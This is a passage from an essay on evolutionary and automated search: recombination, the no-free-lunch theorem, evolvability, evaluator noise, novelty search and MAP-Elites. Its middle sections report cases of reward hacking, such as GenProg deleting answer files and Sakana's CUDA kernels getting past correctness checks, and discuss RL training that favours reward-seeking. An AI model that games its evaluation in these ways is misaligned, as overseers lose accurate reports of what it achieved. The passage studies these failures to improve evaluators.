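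Recombination can do better still. Once every string in a population has exactly *k* zeros, two parents may have no zeros in the same place, so they differ in 2*k* positions. A crossover that takes each bit from either parent at random gets all of these positions right with probability (1/2)<sup>2*k*</sup>, or 1 in 4<sup>*k*</sup>. For *k* = 10, that is about one in a million.

This needs a population that stays diverse, which was hard to prove for realistic settings. *A Tight O(4<sup>k</sup>/p<sub>c</sub>) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump<sub>k</sub>* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) proves it for a genetic algorithm that makes several offspring from each pair of parents and keeps the best. Diversity on the plateau settles close to its maximum, and crossing a gap of *k* bits takes about 4<sup>*k*</sup> trials divided by the crossover probability, plus the trials needed to bring the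 whole population to the gap. At a million trials a second, that suggests seconds or minutes for the ten-bit gap. This is only an indication for a 100-bit string, because the theorem applies to gaps much narrower than the square root of the string length.

Standard algorithms that use mutation without crossover still need on the order of *n*<sup>*k*</sup> trials, however many parents and offspring they use, according to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020).

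### New bests in independent trials

At the edge of a gap, a search makes one independent attempt after another. The general pattern of such attempts is easy to work out. Suppose a machine draws *N* candidates independently and no two have the same score. The *n*th candidate is a new best if it is the highest of the first *n*. Each of those *n* is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/*n*. The expected number of new bests, counting the first candidate, is therefore

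1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* ≈ ln *N* + 0.58

as *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives. That makes about 7.5 new bests after a thousand trials, 14.4 after a million and 21.3 after a billion. The formula holds whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as it stays the same. Individual runs scatter around the average, and the variance given in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (2017) works out to a standard deviation of about 3.6 for a million trials.

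A machine that runs nonstop gains ln 4.38, or about one and a half, extra new bests. The waits between new bests also keep getting longer. After any number of trials, there is an even chance that the same number again will bring no new best, so a search that has run for ten years could easily run for another ten without finding a better result.

The formula only counts new bests. It gives no information about their size, and a single one could be worth the whole wait.

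Cumulative selection avoids this pattern because, as in Dawkins's program, each success becomes the starting point for the next trial. The best of 1,250 random strings of 100 bits has about 66 ones, and the best of a million has about 74. The (1+1) algorithm typically reaches 100 ones within about 1,250 trials.

This works only while altered copies of the best candidate have a reasonable chance of beating it, which is Altenberg's condition. Without that chance, as on his needle landscape, the search is pure guessing. On the Jump plateau, the best candidate is still much closer to the optimum than a random string would be, but failed trials no longer help the search progress.

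The slowdown can also return gradually. If each improvement takes, say, twice as many trials as the one before, the number of improvements grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, even if selection works perfectly. Whether long machine searches slow down this way is an empirical question.

### No free lunch

Although the method matters much more than stamina, no single method is best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a precise version of this claim, the no-free-lunch theorem, in 1997. It applies to searches over a finite set of candidates, each with a score from a finite set. If every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, then all search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well on average.

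Three-bit strings show why. There are eight of them, so if each is either good or bad, there are 256 possible assignments. Suppose a search has tested seven strings and found them all good. Two assignments fit these results, one where the eighth string is good and one where it is bad, so the results give no hint about the eighth. The same is true after fewer tests. Averaged over all 256 assignments, a search that moves toward higher scores therefore does no better than one that moves toward lower scores.

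The theorem assumes that all assignments are equally likely, and real problems don't fit that assumption. For 100-bit strings, almost every assignment is a patternless list with 2<sup>100</sup> entries that no computer could store. Any fitness function a machine can compute comes from a short program, and short programs produce only a tiny, unusually orderly share of the possible lists. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) replaces the assumption with one that makes simpler problems more likely, and under the new assumption some methods outperform others.

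In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint discuss exactly when all search methods perform equally well on average. If all problems in a class are equally likely, this happens if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a problem's scores among the candidates in any way gives another problem in the class. The class of hidden-string matching problems is not closed in this way, because their scores change by exactly one point between neighbours and almost any shuffle destroys that regularity.

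In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, the same two researchers argue that classes of practical problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation. They have also shown that closed classes are a negligible share of all possible classes, but this tells us little about practical problems, since nobody picks problem classes at random. A better reason to doubt that practical classes are closed is that small changes to a nozzle or a schedule usually change its performance only a little, and shuffling the performance values among the designs would destroy that pattern.

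So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that gets better at searching, but any gain has to come from a match between the method and some kind of problem, and something has to produce that match.

Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, gives an example of what a good match can achieve. In his test problem, an even number of points sit on a ring in a hidden order, and the task is to select as many as possible without selecting any two neighbours. The score is the number of selected points, plus a large bonus if the selection contains no neighbours. A random selection almost always contains some, so the (1+1) algorithm tends to raise its score by adding points until it has selected all of them. To earn the bonus with 100 points, it would then have to drop at least fifty in a single trial. Lehre proves that the algorithm's expected time grows exponentially.

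He asked an AI system built on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 to design an algorithm for the problem and prove a limit on its running time in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The resulting algorithm selects two points at a time, and the score shows whether they are neighbours. The algorithm can therefore work its way around the ring, assign the points alternately to two groups, and submit one group as the answer. The expected number of trials grows only as *n*<sup>2</sup>.

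The system worked through a fixed series of stages, from a sketch of the design to the finished proof, and never ran competing algorithms to see which scored best. When Lehre removed the stages and asked the same model for everything at once, it returned random search, the algorithm he had supplied as a starting point.

### What evolution can learn from scores

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks more broadly which mechanisms trial and error can produce in a reasonable time. He treats an organism as a circuit that responds to *n* conditions, each on or off. Every combination of conditions has an ideal response. The circuit gains a point when it gives that response and loses one when it doesn't. Its performance is its average score over the combinations it meets, between −1 and 1.

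A class of ideal responses is evolvable if mutation and selection can get close to any member of it, from any starting circuit, with limited resources. The number of variants per generation, the number of experiences used to score each one, and the number of generations may grow only polynomially with *n* and with the precision required. Selection can use only each variant's overall score, not the details of individual experiences.

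Valiant proves that simple conjunctions, such as "respond if conditions 1 and 4 are both on", are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. Each mutation adds a condition, removes one or swaps one for another. With *n* possible conditions, this gives about *n*<sup>2</sup> variants to try at each step, and the scores guide the search to the right set.

Parity functions are not evolvable. A parity function picks out some of the conditions and responds when an odd number of them are on. Suppose a circuit uses all the right conditions but one. The missing condition is on half the time, so the circuit is right half the time and its performance is zero. A circuit that uses entirely the wrong conditions also scores zero, so the nearly correct circuit has no advantage over it.

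Other kinds of circuit don't help. The squares of any circuit's scores on all the parity functions add up to one, so a circuit can score 0.01 or better on at most 10,000 of them. With 100 conditions, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> parity functions. For nearly every target, all the circuits a search could try score too close to zero to tell apart.

Yet parity functions are easy to learn from individual examples. Each example, with its correct response, gives one linear equation about which conditions matter, and a little over a hundred equations are usually enough to identify the right set out of 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities. Averaging the results into one score loses this information.

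Valiant relates this to the existing theory of learning from statistical queries, in which the learner gets only averages over many examples, not individual ones. Every class that is evolvable in his sense is also learnable this way. Parity functions are the standard example of a class that is not learnable from statistical queries, so they are not evolvable either. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) recounts Vitaly Feldman's proof that, when the distribution of conditions is fixed, the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable using only queries about how well a guess correlates with the target.

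The limit applies to any search that reduces each trial to an overall score, so running such a search for longer does not help it learn parity. A computer can still learn parity by storing its examples and solving the equations.

### Peaks that stay out of reach

Biology seems to show that blind variation can build almost anything, given time. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* with a mathematical model of how long a population needs to discover a gene with a new function. In the model, genes are strings in a four-letter alphabet. Any sequence close enough to a certain ideal one works, and all other sequences score the same.

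Two random sequences differ in about three quarters of their positions, and mutation tends to move a population toward that distance from the ideal. Suppose a sequence differs from the ideal in half its positions. A random mutation hits a wrong letter half the time and corrects it one time in three, so it brings the sequence closer with probability 1/6. It spoils a correct letter with probability 1/2, which makes moving away three times as likely as moving closer. This bias creates a sharp threshold in the model. If the target includes only sequences that differ from the ideal in fewer than three quarters of their positions, the discovery time grows exponentially with the length of the gene.

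For a gene of 1,000 letters, only about one sequence in 10<sup>64</sup> matches the ideal in at least half its positions. Life has had at most about 10<sup>14</sup> bacterial generations, and the Earth holds roughly 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria. Even if every bacterium had tried a new sequence in every generation, they would have tried only about 10<sup>44</sup>. Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that running many independent searches in parallel doesn't make a search feasible if it takes exponential time and starts far from its target.

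They also state that recombination shortens the time by at most a linear factor. That can't hold for every landscape, because Jansen and Wegener built one where recombination reduces an exponential time to a polynomial one. In the model, being close to the target also adds no fitness, except in an extension with one particular kind of slope. Real genes often work a little before they work well, so evolving them is more like searching for Dawkins's phrase than searching a flat landscape.

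Chatterjee and colleagues propose a "regeneration process" as a way to avoid exponential search time. If gene duplication keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence that is only a few mutations from the target, most copies will drift away, but a polynomial number of attempts is enough for one to succeed. With 1,000 letters and two mutations to go, the next two mutations are both right about once in 4.5 million attempts. The search has to return to the good starting point repeatedly, because a single search that starts close and misses will wander off, and its expected time is still exponential. Valiant similarly describes evolution as a series of stages, each of which happens to bring the next target within reach.

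All these obstacles involve flat ground or valleys. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, shows that a landscape can keep evolution from reaching a peak without either, because the path may rise all the way and still be too long. Suppose the path on some 100-bit landscape has 2<sup>50</sup> steps, and only one flip improves the score at each point. A machine making a million trials a second would find several thousand improvements a second and still need nearly 10,000 years to reach the peak.

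Kaznatcheev's earlier work, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), finds such paths in the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes in which each bit's contribution to the score depends on *K* other bits. Even with *K* as low as two, some landscapes have starting points from which every rising path is exponentially long. He also concludes that if a widely held but unproved assumption about how hard local optima are to find is true, no evolutionary process of any kind can reach even a local optimum on all these landscapes in polynomial time.

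The 2013 paper describes landscapes with a single peak that can be reached from every string in fewer than *n* steps, but a search that takes random improvements needs far longer on average. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) describes landscapes without such short routes, even though their bits interact in a sparse, nearly chain-like pattern.

In Kaznatcheev's view, the same result also means that computational complexity allows open-ended evolution on a finite, unchanging landscape, because a population that can't reach a peak never has to stop improving. A tireless machine on such a landscape would keep finding improvements for as long as it ran. But the result guarantees only that better neighbours remain. The improvements may be tiny, and they need not be new in any interesting way.

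These are worst-case results about constructed landscapes. Kaznatcheev suggests possible examples in nature, from single genes to whole organisms, but says that how common they are is an open empirical question. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), a review, describes the length of evolutionary paths as underexplored compared with the problem of local optima.

### Scores and gradients

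Most modern AI systems learn by a method that gets far more information from each trial than a single score. A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one slope per parameter. Calculating it takes only about as much computation as running the network a few times.

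Evolution gets one number instead of a list of slopes. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* says that evolution channels all information about the environment through a "one-dimensional bottleneck", as does reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. In the problem of counting ones, the slopes would show which bits to flip, so the search could finish in one step instead of 1,250 trials.

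Evolution strategies, the descendants of the Berlin method, can still train a neural network. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, each generation makes *N* copies of the network and adds random noise to all the parameters of each copy. It scores the copies and moves the original toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

new parameters = old parameters + *α* × average of (*z*<sub>*i*</sub> × *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>)

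Here *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is the noise added to copy *i*, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is that copy's score relative to the others, and *α* sets the step size. The average is a rough estimate of the gradient. With *N* copies and *d* parameters, where *d* is much larger than *N*, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(*N*/*d*). For thirty copies and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00017, so the step is almost at right angles to the steepest way up.

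Because of figures like this, many researchers believed that the method could not work on large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that it can by fine-tuning every parameter of language models with billions of parameters, without backpropagation or any trick to reduce the number of parameters. This probably works because only a few directions matter much when adjusting a trained model, so noise in the others does little harm. The search also starts close to its target, as in the regeneration process. This result is not evidence that evolution could train such a model from scratch with a comparable amount of computation.

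A single score can also be useful for measuring things that are awkward to differentiate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trains models to judge correctly whether they know something. The score depends on how a model's direct answer to a question relates to its separate answer about whether it knows. Ordinary gradient training works on individual examples and doesn't easily handle a relation between two outputs, whereas an evolution strategy needs only the final score.

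Gradients don't remove the other obstacles either. On the Jump plateau, flipping any single bit lowers the score, so a search that followed the slopes would stall there too. Computer programs have no slopes, because an instruction can add or subtract but can't do something halfway between. A machine that searches for better versions of its own code therefore has to rely on whole trials, and the number it needs will depend on how well its way of generating variants suits the structure of programs.

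## The fitness function: search finds what is scored

A search that learns only from whole trials depends on the evaluator that scores them. Few evaluators meet all four conditions for a good one: it must be practical to run thousands of times, give the same candidate nearly the same score each time, reward partial progress, and give high scores only to candidates that do the job.

### A circuit scored on a real chip

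*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that tested all four. Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a hundred cells and no clock. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. To score a candidate, a PC loaded its string onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, and compared the average output voltage for the two tones.

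Each trial took five seconds, so 50 strings over 5,000 generations required 250,000 trials and about two weeks of measuring. Thompson was busy with another project, so the run "consumed no human time". Tirelessness helped, but only because the trials were short. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one round of some searches on graphics processors takes more than twelve hours. At twelve hours a trial, Thompson's run would have lasted over 340 years.

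His earlier attempts failed because the evaluator checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Averaging the voltage let slight differences affect the score. This mattered at the start, when the best of the fifty random strings produced a constant five volts whatever the tone and scored above zero only because of noise. He also had to adjust the formula to give zero to a circuit that just copied its input to its output. Without that correction, this useless circuit was a local optimum that the search couldn't escape.

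The final circuit worked perfectly and used only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suspected they affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures during the run, but it made errors when he put a light bulb near the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded it into another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

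The circuit had fully satisfied the fitness function. Thompson had scored it on one corner of one chip in one room, so the search did not favor circuits that would work anywhere else. To fix this, he proposed scoring each string on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

### When the best score is luck

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and the evaluator's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 100 scores will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 5 points better than it is. This error grows as the search runs longer, to 7.7 points with 10,000 equally good candidates and 9.7 points with a million. If the noise is independent each time, a machine that measured one unchanged candidate a million times would record about 14 new bests.

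Luck also inflates the winner's score when the candidates really do differ. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner of 100 scores 5.6 points above average but is really only about 1.1 points better. True differences account for a fifth of the variance in the scores, so only a fifth of the winner's apparent lead is real.

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again. The new measurement played no part in choosing the winner, so on average it gives the true quality. It also helps to average repeated measurements of each candidate before choosing. Averaging 25 cuts the noise to 0.4 points, and the winner's true quality is then about 2.3 points above average, close to the 2.5 that a noiseless evaluator would achieve.

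But that takes 2,500 measurements. With a budget of 100, measuring four candidates 25 times each gives a winner just under 1 point better than average, slightly worse than the winner from measuring 100 candidates once each. So it makes sense to measure many candidates once and repeat the measurement only for the leaders. A search with elitism should also keep re-measuring its champion, because otherwise one lucky score can block better candidates for many generations.

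A held-out test, made of cases that play no part in selection, can reveal what repeating the original test can't, which is that a candidate suits only that test, a fault known as overfitting. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to evolve rules for scheduling jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider may take back at any time. Rules scored on a single pattern of availability did worse on other patterns. A held-out test loses its value with use. Picking the best of 100 candidates by their held-out scores makes that test part of the fitness function, and the winner's score is again partly luck.

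Staged evaluation keeps careful testing practical by giving every candidate a quick check and only the survivors a slow one. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a rough cost model, then using increasingly detailed simulators, and finally the real system. Suppose 1,000 candidates get a one-second check, the best 100 a one-minute test, and the best ten a one-hour test. This takes about twelve hours, whereas giving every candidate the one-hour test would take six weeks. However, the quick check may eliminate a candidate that would have scored best on the slow test.

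### High scores for the wrong thing

Averaging repeated scores doesn't help against a candidate that exploits a mistake in the evaluator, because the candidate gets the same high score every time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such cases from researchers who ran the experiments.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving patches and scores each patch by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and to the other candidates.

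In 1997 a researcher named Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

In a third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and programs then evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some passed the test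 by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population itself.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often searches go wrong in this way. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for.

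More trials make a search more likely to find loopholes. If one candidate in a million exploits a flaw, an engineer who tests 100 by hand will almost certainly never see one, but a machine that draws ten million at random almost certainly will, and selection will then multiply that candidate. Fixing one flaw may only expose the next. A team of physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with all the atoms at a single point. After they corrected their energy model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

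### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics processors. Neural networks run on small programs called kernels, which carry out operations such as multiplying two matrices. Engineers write many of them for CUDA, the chipmaker Nvidia's platform, and few people are good at it. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to run, so using AI to speed them up is a modest form of self-improvement.

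In the method described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a language model first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a working kernel. In each round of evolution, the prompt contains up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and several language models propose four new ones. The evaluator times each new kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. An archive of successful kernels supplies examples for later tasks.

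They tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, and reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them. The median speed-up on those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations appeared to run at least fifty times faster. The company advertised gains of 10 to 100 times, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

Within days, outsiders had tested the published kernels. One user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a news report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in Sakana's code and noted that the company's two benchmark runs had given "wildly different results", which should have been a warning. A Twitter user, @main_horse, helped identify a more serious fault, which was that some kernels avoided the correctness check by exploiting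 how the evaluation code handled memory. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared this to the system marking its own homework.

Sakana apologized, strengthened the evaluator and promised to revise its results. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces the company's statement, which reports the exploit in "a number of cases" and mentions other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The revised report describes the memory exploit as occurring in "a small percentage of cases" and still lists speed-ups of fifty times or more. Chief executive David Ha expected the real gain to be closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

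The company's later work supports the lower figure. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran an improved version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they dropped the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels showed fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, for example by leaving out redundant operations or giving fixed outputs for particular inputs. Four fake hundredfold speed-ups among 200 tasks would add about 2 to the average.

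The replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and times each kernel in several ways. Language models also screen the proposals, and four of eight in each round go on to the hardware, where compiling one kernel takes at least a minute. For the operations a network uses to compute its answers, screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent. The search still found real speedups of up to 2.5 times. But some simpler kernels lost speed on input sizes not used in the search, so they had overfitted even to the better benchmark.

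*Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the original failure to a missing held-out test, since kernels could pass on the benchmark's inputs and fail on others of the same declared kind. Later researchers also had to filter out the faulty results. Before comparing its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems. If that kernel gamed the test, it was rejected and the next fastest was reviewed. This order makes sense because ranking by speed puts the fake speed-ups first.

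### Which traits spread under selection by reward

An equation by George Price, whose work Altenberg used to analyze genetic algorithms, shows why an exploit can spread as easily as a skill. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives it in this form:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *w* is a candidate's fitness, the number of offspring it has, and *z* measures some trait. Bars mark averages over the population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the trait's average over one generation. The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together, and the last term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

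Suppose half the candidates exploit a loophole (*z* = 1) and have two offspring each, while the other half (*z* = 0) have one each. Average fitness is 1.5 and the covariance is 0.25, so without mutation the share of exploiters rises by 0.25/1.5, from one half to two thirds. The equation would give the same result if *z* marked real skill at the task, because the result depends only on how the trait is related to the number of offspring.

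Reinforcement learning usually trains a single model instead of breeding a population. It adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely, so different tendencies compete inside one model. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to study when training favors reward-seeking (reasoning about how to get the reward) over behavior that earns the reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more varied training favors reward-seeking. A likely reason is that a habit suited to one task is reinforced only on that task, while reasoning about the reward can earn reward on all of them.

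In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. For it to still dominate, each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a behavior that is already common gets more chances to earn reward, so training strengthens it further.

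Neither model shows how often real training produces reward-seeking. If real training does produce it, evaluators will have a harder job than they had with GenProg's patches, because a model that reasons about its score can look for loopholes rather than find them by chance.

### Tasks with reliable evaluators

Computer proof checking is close to an ideal evaluator. A program such as Lean gives the same result every time and is very hard to fool, although someone still has to make sure the theorem it checks is the intended one. But a proof either passes or fails, so measuring partial progress requires another score.

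Automated search is also well suited to making software faster. According to Cheng and colleagues, it works best when the change affects a small, separate piece of code, the better of two versions is easy to identify, and testing is cheap. A load balancer, which divides work among machines, meets all three conditions. One can measure how evenly it spreads the work and check that no task goes missing. In most of their case studies, the search matched or beat the best human designs within hours, for tens of dollars at most.

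Other software is harder to score. No general method can decide whether an arbitrarily rewritten database query will always return the same results as the original, so an evaluator has to rely on examples or allow only rewrites that are known to be safe. Distributed protocols depend on many interacting parts, and accurate simulators that take little compute are hard to build for whole operating systems or databases, as *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) acknowledges. Testing a data system under different workloads and failures can take hours per attempt and weeks per project, according to *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026).

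Research claims in general are even harder to check. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) points out that checking a theorem, a causal analysis and a security claim takes different kinds of expertise, and that automated checkers still miss many serious errors. Even in systems research, much of the work lies outside the search loop. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 31 doctoral students and found that they spent about 42 percent of their time designing and evaluating algorithms. The rest went on work such as choosing the problem, building the evaluator and writing the paper.

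A machine that works on itself faces the same differences. It can check within seconds whether a new sorting routine is faster and still sorts correctly. Finding out whether a change has made it better at research could take months, and the result might rest on a few noisy trials.

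## Rewarding difference: novelty search and archives

An evaluator can be accurate, free of noise and impossible to cheat, and still lead a search into a dead end if the problem is deceptive. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, a woven tube grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and the way out starts with pushing them together. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed taking the goal out of the scoring and rewarding candidates for doing something new.

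### Deception in a maze

They tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that indicated roughly where the goal lay. They searched for a network that could get the robot to the goal within a fixed time, rather than for a route on a map.

The obvious fitness function rewards robots for ending close to the goal. Suppose the goal is ten meters north of the start, behind a wall, and the only open route first goes south. A robot that drives north and stops at the wall ends one meter from the goal. Another gets around the first corner of the southern route and ends fifteen meters away. The second robot is nearer to a solution, but it scores far worse, so selection drops it. Once every robot in the population drives into the wall, a single mutation has to produce a network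 that can follow most of the southern route.

### Novelty search

Novelty search keeps the rest of the loop and changes only the score:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behavior in numbers. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the point where the robot ended.
2. Find the *k* candidates with the most similar behavior, looking in both the current population and an archive of past candidates. They used *k* = 15 and a population of 250.
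3. Take the mean distance to those *k* neighbours as the candidate's novelty.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the most novel candidates and repeat. Check whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only in order to know when to stop.

As a formula, the novelty of candidate *x* with nearest neighbours *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> is

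*ρ*(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>1</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>*k*</sub>)] / *k*

With *k* = 3, a robot at the wall might have neighbours 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 meters away, which gives a novelty of 0.2. If the robot on the southern route has neighbours 4, 5 and 6 meters away, its novelty is 5, so it becomes a parent. When its descendants crowd that corner, their novelty falls, and robots that end somewhere else, such as farther along the route, score highest.

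Novelty search differs from trying every possible network because it treats the many networks that drive into the same wall as one behavior. The archive also discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that a search with too small an archive can cycle.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run. As a control, they also gave candidates random scores.

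| Score | Medium maze solved | Mean trials, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, scoring by closeness to the goal worked no better than random scoring. Novelty search took 35,109 trials on average when it succeeded. Average progress had leveled off by 75,000 trials for all three methods, so letting the goal-based runs continue to 250,000 achieved very little. The goal-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs. At that rate, a machine that restarted it after every failure would need more than three million trials on average to solve the maze once. Novelty search would need about 42,000, allowing for its rare failures. Changing the score therefore reduced the expected number of trials more than seventyfold, a much larger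 gain than a machine gets from running without rest.

The method also worked on a harder task, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. A fitness function that rewards distance favors robots that fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until the robot runs out of them, and then the easiest new thing to do is stay upright. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for the distance-based search.

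### Picbreeder and stepping stones

The robot at the first southern corner is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate from which the search can reach a good one. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", because the stepping stones to an objective don't resemble it.

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more parents from 15 images, and the site produced 15 variants. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the brightness or color of each point from its coordinates. The site evolved these networks with the same algorithm that Lehman and Stanley used for their robots.

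One of the best-known pictures is a skull that appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors included images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a person trying to breed a skull would have had no reason to choose them. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used Picbreeder's algorithm to search for the skull, scoring each image by its similarity to it. All 20 runs failed. Each run lasted 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million trials, whereas the original line of descent had involved about 1,100 images. A Picbreeder user had bred a picture of an eye in 12 generations. When that picture was the target, the search reached it in only one of 20 runs, after 4,840 generations.

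The comparison favors Picbreeder more than it seems to, because its users didn't have to produce that skull and would have been just as pleased with a car or a butterfly. Hitting a chosen target is much harder than finding something good among many possibilities. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that even a person could hardly breed the skull again from scratch, but reply that an algorithm can be valuable for steadily producing interesting things, even if it can't produce the same thing twice.

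Picbreeder also relied on people to judge which odd shapes were worth pursuing, and people get tired. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced these human judges with AI models that can interpret images. The models discovered novel pictures, but the results differed from those of the human version. To find out why, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' choices and making the models behave differently from one another.

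### MAP-Elites and islands

Novelty search pays no attention to quality. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, keeps both quality and variety. The user chooses a performance score and a few features by which candidates should differ, and divides the range of each feature into steps. This makes a grid, and each cell stores the best candidate found so far with that combination of features. The algorithm then works as follows:

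1. Make some random candidates, measure their features and performance, and put each in its cell. If two belong in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its candidate.
3. Measure the copy's features and performance to find out which cell it belongs in.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate. Otherwise discard it.
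5. Return to step 2.

Suppose the candidates are walking robots, the score is speed in centimeters per second, and the features are height and weight. The grid below shows the effect of four trials, with arrows marking the cells that changed.

| Height | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12 | 9 → 11 | empty |
| Medium | 7 → 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Tall | empty → 3 | 4 | 5 |

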